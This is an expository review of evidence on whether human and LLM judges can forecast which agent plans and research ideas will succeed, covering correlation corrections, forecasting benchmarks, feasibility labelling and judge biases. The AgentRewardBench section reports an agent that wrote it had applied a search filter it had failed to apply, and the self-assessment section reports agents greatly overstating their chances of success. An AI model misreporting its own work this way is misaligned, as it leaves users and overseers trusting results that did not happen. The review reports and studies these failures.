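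In a separate study, the researchers had three models run 40 tasks to the end, with each plan and without one. Having a plan changed the success rate by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points. Both extremes come from the 12 AgentDojo tasks, for which the researchers give no confidence intervals. For the customer service tasks, all 12 confidence intervals include or touch zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, always followed the stated priority on the airline tasks, but its success rate was 31% without a plan, 31% with one plan and 33% with the other. The plans also increased its token use by about half.

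The difference between the two plans matters more to a judge who has to choose one. In customer service, it ranged from −7.7 to +5.1 points, and every interval included zero. This isn't surprising, because the researchers chose tasks in which either order was acceptable. Some of the intervals are wide (one runs from −22 to +7), so the order may matter more than these averages suggest. But if two plans differ only in a detail like this, even an excellent judge will have very little basis for choosing between them, and a developer could infer almost nothing about which will succeed from a strong preference for one.

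### Good plans in unreliable hands

A sound plan can also fail because the agent can't carry it out. To separate planning failures from execution failures, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave web agents plans for 104 tasks on live websites. The plans were based on experts' descriptions of each task's essential stages. GPT-5 nano completed every stage of only 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. With the same plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%.

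Many of the errors had nothing to do with planning. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions left the web page unchanged, and about a third of its attempts to go straight to a web address led to pages that didn't exist. All three agents are small, cheap models. Stronger agents would presumably make fewer of these errors, so the quality of the plan could account for a larger share of their failures. The success rates are approximate because they come from an LLM judge, and the researchers checked only a subset of its verdicts by hand.

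Bad execution can make an accurate judge look unreliable, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of a set of plans are sound and succeed 40% of the time, and the rest are flawed and succeed 10% of the time. A perfect judge would sort every plan correctly, but the correlation between its verdicts and the results of single runs would be only 0.35. If one sound and one flawed plan were each run once, both would fail 54% of the time. Counting ties as half, the judge's pairwise accuracy would be 65%.

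Aghzal and colleagues also let agents revise a plan once after getting stuck. The revised plans were less like the experts' plans. Among plans in ordinary prose, the share of expert steps with an exact match fell from 61% to 56%. Yet agents completed more of the stages in the revised plans and succeeded at more tasks. Part of the gain may come from having a second try, but the agents had also learned how the websites worked. A judge who rated plans by similarity to an expert's would have scored the revised plans lower, even though they worked better for these agents.

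### How much noise can hide

Random errors in either the scores or the results push a correlation towards zero. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 by how much:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_{\text{judge}} \times R_{\text{success}}}$$

Each *R* is a reliability, the expected correlation between two independent measurements of the same things. Researchers could estimate the judge's reliability by having it score the same plans twice, and the reliability of success by having the same executor carry out the same plans twice. The true correlation is what they would find if they could average away all the random error.

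If the true correlation is 0.5, the judge's reliability is 0.5 and the reliability of success is 0.4, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √0.20, or about 0.22. The scores would then seem to explain 5% of the variation in success, instead of the 25% they would explain without the noise. In the example of sound and flawed plans, the reliability of a single run is only 0.12, so even a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of at most 0.35 with success.

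Scores that hardly vary cause a similar problem, known as restricted range. It often arises when a capable model writes every plan, as in the Planorama study of human users, because there are few bad plans for the judge to catch. If *u* is the spread of scores in the narrow sample divided by their spread in a more varied one, the usual correction for a straight-line relationship gives

$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

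If a judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with success in a varied sample of plans, the correlation falls to about 0.22 in a narrower sample with only 40% of the spread. The same judge would look much better if the narrower sample included more bad plans.

Noise alone probably can't explain the ALFWorld results. DeepSeek-V4 without a plan solved 44% of tasks in a single run and 60% at least once in three runs. A rough calculation from those two figures puts the reliability of a single result at nearly 0.6. Even if the judge's reliability was as low as 0.4, the measured correlation would be about half the true one, according to Spearman's formula. The 20 correlations average 0.03, so correcting for noise would raise the average only to about 0.06.

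Restricted range is a more promising explanation. The three largest correlations all came from search plans, which had the lowest average scores and therefore the most room to vary. But the largest was only 0.181, and the differences between modes could easily be chance. Neither formula corrects for the mixing of easy and hard tasks. To remove that problem, researchers would need several plans of clearly different quality for each task and many runs of each plan with the same executor.

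### Where better plans made a difference

Larger differences between plans do affect results. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which a coding agent tried to fix real software bugs. The agent's standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and check the patch. Agents fixed more bugs with this plan than with no plan, and a poor plan was worse than no plan. A judge who can reliably spot a poor plan should therefore be able to prevent some failures.

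Poor plans may be hard to recognise. Liu and colleagues also tried adding steps based on good engineering practice, such as running the project's existing tests before looking for the bug. These steps could reduce success, particularly when they didn't fit the way the model usually worked, yet an experienced programmer might well have rated the longer plan higher. As with the expert plans for websites, a plan's value depends partly on which agent will use it, so a judge may need to know about the agent as well as the task.

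The most encouraging evidence for plan scores comes from call centres. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) studied agents that answer managers' questions about large collections of customer calls, such as how quality scores differ between call types. It compared three versions of a system on 200 questions: one without a plan, one with reference plans prepared by human annotators, and one with plans written by a language model. An LLM judge read all three answers to each question and picked the best, with ties allowed.

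| Version of the system | Best answer, alone or tied |
|---|---|
| Human-written reference plans | 58.7% |
| No plan | 42.75% |
| Model-written plans | 33.3% |

The reference plans also received much higher plan scores than the model-written ones, and Nathan and colleagues take this as evidence that plan quality and answer quality are positively correlated. The gap in answer quality is large enough to suggest that the reference plans really were better. But the scoring method rates each plan against the reference plan for the same question, so the reference plans were bound to score well. And with only two sets of plans, we can't tell from the averages whether the higher-scoring plans within each set led to better answers.

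The measure of success is also weak, because the LLM judge was told to rely only on the text of the answers and couldn't check whether a reported percentage was right. It rewarded answers that were relevant, complete and free of padding, so a confident answer with the wrong figures could still score well. Approval of a completed run can be badly misleading. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents talking to simulated customers, 57.5% of the conversations that a panel rated as satisfactory had failed the task.

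The version without a plan also beat the one with model-written plans. A developer who had asked a judge to choose between two of those plans might therefore have got a better answer by using neither.

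## Whether experts and models can forecast which research plan will work

A research proposal is a long plan that states a goal, describes a method and lists the experiments that would test it. Experts often rate proposals before anyone carries them out. In machine learning, the result is usually a score, so it is fairly easy to check whether the proposals they favoured did better.

### Ratings before and after the work

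Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, which took 103 hours on average. The ideas were all new ways of prompting language models. Human experts wrote 19 of them, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. In an earlier study, other experts had rated the ideas as written proposals. Each researcher named some topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning who had written it. They could adjust details such as the datasets, but not the method. They then wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers rated without knowing where the ideas came from.

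| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before execution, AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on all four measures. After execution, they scored lower on all four, although none of these later differences is significant when each idea counts once. But the scores of AI ideas fell significantly more than those of human ideas on every measure. Funding the ideas with the best initial ratings would have tended to favour AI ideas, and probably would not have produced better research.

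The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before execution, many reviewers assumed that the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". This reviewer judged how good the idea would be if it worked, without considering how likely it was to work. After execution, nearly all the reviews discussed the results. For example, one idea for making chatbots more empathetic did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

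Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals. A careful reader could have found some of these problems there, so the mistakes in the early reviews came partly from inattention, not just from the lack of results.

Some proposals were hard to carry out as written. One AI idea relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Another called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate the outputs, which an early reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher given the idea used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers dropped human evaluations in this way from six of the 24 AI ideas and from none of the human ideas. Excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

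Si and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the early and late scores for each idea:

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas (24) | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Human ideas (19) | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Effectiveness is the measure closest to a forecast, because early reviewers rated how well they expected the method to work and later reviewers rated how well it had worked. The two ratings are weakly correlated for both AI and human ideas. But with so few ideas, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.40 for the AI ideas, or 0.46 for the human ones, to be distinguishable from zero. The true correlation for the AI ideas could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, so the ratings may have been worthless as forecasts or moderately useful.

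### Experts who were asked for a forecast

A narrower question makes it harder for reviewers to rate an idea by assuming it works. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from the same conference paper and asked which one had won on more benchmarks. The descriptions of the methods left out all results.

Panels of five experts voted on 45 pairs about language models, and each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%. A GPT-4.1 model that was fine-tuned (trained further) on past results and could look up older papers was right on 29, or 64.4%.

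With 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 35% to 63% for the experts and from 50% to 77% for the model. Both judged the same pairs, so the strength of the evidence for the model's lead depends on how often they disagreed. A lead this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if they disagreed on nine pairs and the model was right on eight, but it would arise by chance about one time in five if they disagreed on 21 and the model was right on 14.

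Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time. That is only six percentage points above the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. The experts may have done better on easier pairs, since Wen and colleagues describe these 45 as a challenging subset. The fine-tuned model did better on the full set than on these 45.

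### Learning from past outcomes

GPT-4.1 was correct on about 52% of all 1,585 test pairs before fine-tuning and 77% after training on 6,000 other pairs. Every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended, so that data couldn't have contained the result of the comparison.

The score before fine-tuning may understate the models' skill. Wen and colleagues showed the models each pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if it changed with the order. A model that guessed randomly each time would score 25% under this rule, while the experts, who answered once, would have scored 50% by guessing.

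Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, write the quantity that such training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid g, h_A, h_B)$$

where *g* is the research goal, *h* with a subscript A or B is one of the two ideas, and *y* is the one that did better. The penalty is 0.11 if the model gave the winner a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50%, and 2.30 at 10%. Developers can train a reward model by the same method, except that *y* is then the idea that a person preferred. The mathematics is the same, but one model learns what wins and the other learns what people choose.

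Mule and colleagues used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. Their fine-tuned model, with only 8 billion parameters, was right on 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. The test was easier than Wen and colleagues' because the two ideas in a pair always had clearly different scores and the training and test ideas came from similar years.

Forecasters trained on published work could learn to favour the newer idea, because authors rarely publish a new method that loses to the old ones. But Wen and colleagues found that their model was about as accurate when the older idea had won. They also had a language model suggest other features that might sway the forecaster, such as how specialised an idea was, and tested 289 of them. On average, accuracy was 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. The forecaster evidently relied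 on such features to some extent, but it was usually right even when they didn't help.

A test on unpublished work is less conclusive. Wen and colleagues paired ideas from the 100-hour projects with the baselines that researchers had compared them to. The model was right on 63.6% of 33 pairs, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

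### Forecasts from code and past experiments

A finished program settles nearly all the choices that a research idea leaves open. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models compare complete programs that agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks. Over 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. A rule that always picked the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. The pairs were drawn from only 895 programs, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would.

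On a smaller set of pairs, adding a written description of the data to the code raised accuracy from 56.7% to 61.3%. With a description of the wrong data, accuracy was 56.8%, so the gain came from the description's content, not its length. Choosing from longer lists was much harder, and the top-ranked program was the best one only 31.1% of the time.

Other leading models have done somewhat better, though on different pairs. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), Foster, Al Omari and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,000 pairs of candidate solutions. Their accuracy ranged from 64.7% to 67.4%. Another model that read all three models' reasoning before deciding reached 69.4%.

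The newest models can also predict how much a change to a program will affect its score. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) showed five models a working program, its score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate over 269 changes. It predicted the direction of the effect correctly for 82% of them, and its predictions correlated with the results at about 0.70 (an R² of 0.49). Every model underestimated large effects.

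That correlation is far higher than the near-zero correlations between plan scores and success in ALFWorld, but the researchers deliberately created a wide range of outcomes by asking for half of the changes to make the score worse. A developer's agent normally proposes only changes meant to improve it. If limiting the changes in this way halved the spread of outcomes, the correlation would fall from 0.70 to about 0.44, according to the earlier formula for restricted range, and R² would fall to about 0.19.

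Records of past experiments seem to help models forecast results more than extra reasoning does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 predicted the effects of changes to how developers train and run language models. Rank correlation, which measures how well the predicted order matches the real one on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 with records from the same research setting. Among 13 models compared in one setting, the weakest with records did slightly better than the strongest without. Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at low effort raised the correlation to 0.89.

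All these figures may soon be out of date. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures a related skill by how little computing a model's experiments need to match a human expert's score on a fixed problem. On this measure, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

### Predicted outputs and real ones

A judge might also do better if given a prediction of what each program will do. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on about 497,000 logged runs to predict what a program will print, including error messages and its score. On new programs for familiar tasks, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger models without this training.

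The researchers then had an LLM judge choose among four candidate programs by comparing them in pairs. It did this from 150 starting points, once with the code alone and once with the predicted outputs as well. With the predictions, the chosen programs' average leaderboard position rose from the 13th percentile to the 15th. In full 12-hour searches, the agent averaged the 47th percentile with this judge and the 45th without any predictions, a difference well within the margin of error.

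Using the predictions directly worked better than passing them to a judge. A rule that picked the program with the best predicted score, plus a bonus for uncertainty, reached the 52nd percentile. The bonus made the rule more likely to pick promising programs that the predictor might have underrated. Another approach ran a program only when the predictor had low confidence and otherwise used the prediction. This cut running time by 30% to 40% without a clear loss of quality.

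Real outputs helped a judge much more in Foster and colleagues' study. They let an agent based on GPT-5 run small trials, such as training on part of the data, before a model chose between two candidates. Accuracy rose to 78.5% with five minutes of trials and 84.0% with four hours. Five minutes of trials raised accuracy more than combining three leading models that only read the code.

### When a judgement can be proved wrong

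A developer can check a forecast of which research plan will score higher by running both plans, then count the errors and train on them. A judgement of which plan is "better" can't be checked this way until someone defines "better", so researchers usually have to score such judgements against other people's opinions.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores, and the benchmark kept the judgements they were strongly confident about. Human researchers matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time. The benchmark measures how far a model shares researchers' preferences, so if the researchers shared a mistaken preference, a model that avoided the mistake would score lower. There may be no good alternative for now,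 because much safety research concerns future systems and has no result to measure yet.

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), agents using six recent models each proposed five small experiments based on a new paper. Each agent estimated the probability that each result would pass a threshold the agent had set, and ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments.

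The probabilities were more accurate than a forecast that used only how often other experiments had passed, with an average squared error of 0.192 compared with 0.240 (lower is better). The rankings are harder to assess. An agent's first choice matched the experiment that a panel of models later valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for random picks. But picking whichever experiment the agent had written down first would have matched about as often. The panel had seen the results but was still giving an opinion, so the agents may have ranked the experiments better or worse than these figures suggest.

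The outcome a forecast predicts may not be the one that matters. In Kanke's study, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter tests than the other models. Their sound experiments passed 25% of the time, while those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 52% of the time. Half of the sound experiments that failed their test still produced informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. A developer who selected experiments by their chance of passing would favour easy tests.

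### Forecasting ordinary agent plans

Most agent plans can also be judged by forecasting whether they will succeed. A developer could ask how likely each flight plan is to get the traveller onto a Thursday flight for less than $600 in total, instead of asking which plan is better. The ALFWorld judge described earlier scored plans against a list of criteria. Its scores might have been more useful if it had been asked for a probability of success instead.

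Judges who are asked for a forecast can still forecast poorly. Wen and colleagues' experts were asked a clear question about results and did no better than chance. Users in the Planorama study answered a question that also called for a forecast, and they did little better. Asking for a forecast still helps, because developers can check the answers against results, discover such failures, and train on the results.

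Machine-learning experiments are also easier to forecast than many agent tasks, partly because their results depend less on the executor. Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and 58 produced nearly the same result with both. In ALFWorld, by contrast, changing the executor nearly doubled the success rate. A forecaster of agent plans should therefore learn from runs by the executor that will be used, or a similar one.

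Many of these forecasters also saw finished code, which is much more detailed than a plan. When Bansal and colleagues provided only the description of the idea, without the code, the three strongest models were less accurate, although most of the differences were within the margin of error.

The best forecasters had learned from many results in the same setting. The accuracy of the model that predicts program outputs fell from 77.9% to 53.3% on three tasks left out of its training. An airline with thousands of logged bookings could train a forecaster for its own agent, but a developer whose agent is doing a job for the first time has no such records.

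## How human and model judges differ in their errors

Without records of past runs, a developer needs a person or a general-purpose model to judge the plan. The choice depends on the mistakes each tends to make. Most direct comparisons of human and model judges use completed runs, where a judge sees far more than in a plan, so faults that judges miss in a run are probably even harder to find in a plan.

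### Infeasible steps

The largest known difference concerns feasibility. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to label every step of agents' runs on 305 computer tasks, each split into about nine subgoals that build on one another. The labels recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. A subgoal was infeasible if, for example, it called for a menu option that didn't exist. The researchers then gave whole runs, including the screenshots, to models from the GPT-5.6 family and asked for the same labels.

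People marked only 15.3% of the labels infeasible, so a judge who called everything feasible would be right 84.7% of the time. The researchers used a stricter measure called macro-F1. Precision is the share of a judge's positive labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true positives that the judge finds. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

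Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with "infeasible" as the positive label and one with "feasible". A judge who calls every plan feasible gets 92% on the "feasible" score and zero on the "infeasible" score, for a macro-F1 of 46%.

| Macro-F1 | Which subgoal | Feasible | Progress | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent human reviewer | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, maximum reasoning | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 |
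| GPT-5.6-Sol, no reasoning | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 |

With maximum reasoning, the model was nearly as good as people at recognising completed subgoals. This may overstate its ability, because a completion label counted only if the model had already got the step's other labels right. It was much worse than people at judging feasibility, and did worse with more reasoning. The share of labels it marked infeasible fell from 9.7% to 5.1%, so it can't have found more than a third of the infeasible cases that people found. If the scores and percentages cover the same steps, it found about a fifth.

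Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is partly subjective, since an option can seem missing until someone opens the right submenu. But two people working independently agreed well on feasibility (a kappa of 0.85), so ambiguity can explain only a small part of the gap. Perhaps longer reasoning produces more ways a step might have worked. The decline isn't universal, since the smallest model in the family scored 58.9 both without reasoning and with the maximum. The researchers couldn't test other companies' models, which failed on requests containing hundreds of screenshots.

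A judge with this weakness would be poorly suited to finding the fault in Plan A, which relies on a refund that the fare doesn't allow.

### Lenient judges and strict ones

Judges also differ in how readily they call a run a success. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 LLM judges with six experts, using 1,302 runs by web agents. The experts judged whether each run had succeeded, whether it had caused side effects, and whether the agent had repeated itself needlessly.

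None of the 12 model judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs that each judge passed had failed. GPT-4o had the highest precision, 69.8%, and the lowest was 52.5%. Many of the errors came from accepting the agent's own account. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge wrote that it had bought the cereal.

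The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had the opposite weakness. They rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful, but had a precision of 83.8%. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave the same answer in a full sentence.

Such errors can change which agent looks better. On one benchmark, experts found that an agent using GPT-4o succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and one using Qwen2.5-VL on 33.3%, but rule-based checks and the GPT-4o judge both gave the Qwen agent the higher success rate.

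Later papers have evaluated newer judges on the same test. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to look for the decisive screenshot and then examine it closely. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested several current models on a subset of 292 runs, giving them text descriptions of the pages instead of screenshots.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
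| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning (292 runs) | 81.1% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (292 runs) | 88.9% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning (292 runs) | 89.3% | 54.3% |

Like the rules, the newest general-purpose models pass few bad runs but reject many good ones. The success rate on these runs would have been about 19% based on Opus 5.5's judgements, compared with 32% based on the experts'.

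A judge that is too strict is easier to correct than one that cannot tell successes from failures. The judges gave each run a probability of success, and Subramanian counted anything above 50% as a pass. AUROC, a measure that does not depend on that threshold, is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Opus 5.5 scored 0.93, so it ranked the runs well, and a lower threshold would have recovered many of the successes it rejected. The four general-purpose judges were still poor at detecting side effects, with F1 scores between 27% and 34%.

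On harder cases, a human expert was more lenient than a judge using GPT-5.5. Wan and colleagues compared the two on 278 runs whose outcome their own system had classed as unclear. The expert had 80.3% precision and 84.1% recall, while the model had 87.2% and 70.3%, so the expert passed more failed runs but rejected fewer successful ones.

### Agents that expect to succeed

Agents have been much too optimistic when judging work done by their own model. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 real programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success, either from the task alone or after reading the finished code. It could read the project's files but not run anything.

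| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after execution | AUROC before execution | AUROC after execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before execution, when they had less information. The differences are well within the margin of error, and even the best scores are barely distinguishable from guessing. The early estimates were not always lower, since Gemini's averaged 99%.

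One case suggests why seeing the finished work might make a judgement less accurate. An agent was asked to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, it estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. After reading code that used a plausible name, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed. A detailed plan could mislead a reader in the same way, by filling a gap in their knowledge with a confident guess.

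Kaddour and colleagues also told agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points on successful code and 12 points on failed code, so the estimates became less optimistic but no better at distinguishing successes from failures. The other two models' estimates fell further on failures than on successes, but the differences could be due to chance.

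These models are about a year old, and the strict judges in Subramanian's test are newer. His test isn't enough to conclude that models have stopped being overconfident, because the judges assessed other models' work on websites, not their own model's code.

### People who trust plausible plans

People can be just as optimistic about plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people were given plans that GPT-3.5 had written for six everyday tasks. Three plans were correct and three were flawed. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, correct the agent during execution, do both, or neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right result.

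The table shows the 63 people who could change nothing, so their answers are judgements of the original plans.

| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan (out of 5) | People who trusted it | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
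| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied, although success rates ranged from almost zero to almost 100%. Participants, including those who could intervene only during execution, trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones.

Some of this trust was reasonable. He and colleagues count trust in the credit card plan as a mistake, but that plan usually worked. The plan for Japan was sound, but it failed because the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have learned by reading the plan.

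The currency plan is a clearer case of human error. It put two transactions into one step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. People who could edit plans had a tutorial that explained this rule, but most of them didn't fix the plan, and only 10% to 13% of their runs succeeded.

Editing also damaged good plans. The average rating of the three correct plans fell from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the task and group. For the alarm task, success fell from around 92% to 78%. Across all six tasks, 54% of runs succeeded with no human involvement and 56% succeeded when people could both edit the plan and correct the agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking people to approve or improve a plan is therefore a weak safeguard by itself, at least when the people are crowd workers with little at stake.

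People judge plans better when they can see all the relevant facts. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were wrong, and participants judged 76% of them correctly. They also trusted the language model less than a conventional planner that was always right (4.0 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale), although they had sometimes already seen whether a planner's previous plan was correct.

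Accuracy rose to 88% when the language model's plans came with explanations, each of which began by stating whether the plan was correct. Participants read the explanation before deciding, so the rise may not be the benefit of explanation that Chen and colleagues take it to be. More surprisingly, participants still got 12% of the decisions wrong.

In another condition, participants could have the model rewrite a plan from a step they chose. Their trust seemed to rise and their accuracy to fall to 69%, but the sample was too small for either change to be reliable. In a study by He and colleagues, people who could edit plans became less confident in them, so taking part in planning doesn't always increase trust.

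### Order, length and authorship

Some biases distort comparisons regardless of what the plans contain. An order bias favours a plan because of its position, a length bias favours the longer plan, and a self-preference bias favours plans that the judge's own model wrote. All three fit into the Bradley–Terry formula. If A comes first, the difference *u*(A) − *u*(B) becomes

$$u(A) - u(B) + b + w_L(L_A - L_B) + w_S(S_A - S_B)$$

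where *b* is the advantage of coming first, *L* is a plan's length, and *S* is 1 if the judge's own model wrote the plan and 0 otherwise. Swapping the plans reverses the sign of *b* but leaves the other two biases unchanged. Showing each pair in both orders can therefore cancel an order bias, but not a preference for length or for the judge's own style.

Subramanian measured order bias on 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions. Swapping the order changed 29% of Claude Haiku 5.5's verdicts and 10% of those from GPT-5.6 without reasoning. With reasoning, the figures were only 1.4% for GPT-5.6 and 2.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. If a developer used a judge like Haiku, always showed planner A's work first, and all the changed verdicts favoured the first plan, planner A would appear to beat an equally good planner 65% of the time. This bias is easy to avoid, and the strongest judges show little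 of it.

Length is harder to deal with because a longer plan may really be better. Plan B in the flight example is longer because it checks the fare rules, so a judge with a length bias would choose it for the wrong reason. The same judge might choose Plan A if somebody padded it with polite messages to the traveller. Length can also affect human and model judges in opposite ways, as it did in the Planorama trivia questions.

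To measure judges' bias toward elaborate answers, Subramanian used pairs in which either the right or the wrong answer was more elaborate. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, accuracy was 11 points lower for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 19 points lower for Haiku 5.5. He didn't run this test on judges that reason before answering.

Extra length may sway a model judge less than signs of authority do. In another of Subramanian's tests, lengthening the wrong answer changed only 3% of Opus 5.5's verdicts, but adding a reference to a book changed 31%. Plan A might similarly gain from citing "the airline's refund policy", even though the ticket would still be non-refundable.

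*BabelJudge* (2026) describes length bias in comparisons of agents' runs too. It also describes judges overlooking calls to nonexistent tools and wrong values given to real ones. Either oversight would hide an infeasible step in a plan.

Self-preference is difficult to measure because a model's own work may deserve the higher score. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than another model's. But Gemini also preferred GPT's code, by 19 points, and GPT's code succeeded more often than Gemini's. At least part of the apparent self-preference is therefore probably a difference in quality.

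Wang and colleagues were reassured that GPT-5.6-Sol, as a judge, ranked its own runs below those of four Claude models on the share of tasks with every feasible subgoal completed. On the share of individual subgoals completed, however, the three GPT-5.6 models ranked highest. Without human labels for the same runs, neither ranking can show whether the judge was fair. A developer who compares a new planner with a rival's can avoid this problem by using a judge from a third company.

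### Why agreement with people can mislead

Researchers often test a model judge by how well it matches human choices. This rewards the model for copying people's mistakes as well as their good judgements. For example, the majority of Planorama users picked the more helpful plan in only 54% of pairs. A model that always picked the more helpful plan would therefore agree with the majority on only 54% of pairs, and would look like a worse judge than a model that copied the majority every time.

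Training a model judge on many people's choices removes some errors. Careless slips usually differ from person to person, so they tend to cancel out, and the model may do better than a typical individual. But the model will learn errors that nearly everyone makes, such as trusting a plan that puts two transactions into one step.

Subramanian's results show that one judge can agree with people about as closely as another and still be correct less often. He tested pplx-decider, a fast judge that returns probabilities without writing any text. Its scores correlated with people's ratings of helpfulness at 0.50, compared with 0.43 for Opus 5.5, a difference within the margin of error. On the difficult questions, however, it chose the correct answer 81% of the time, compared with 95% for Opus. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with people would have had no reason to prefer Opus.

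### When a second judge helps

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right on 70% of pairs and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. But if 20% of the pairs contain a flaw that leads every judge to the wrong choice, the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many judges are added. Each judge could still be right on 70% of pairs.

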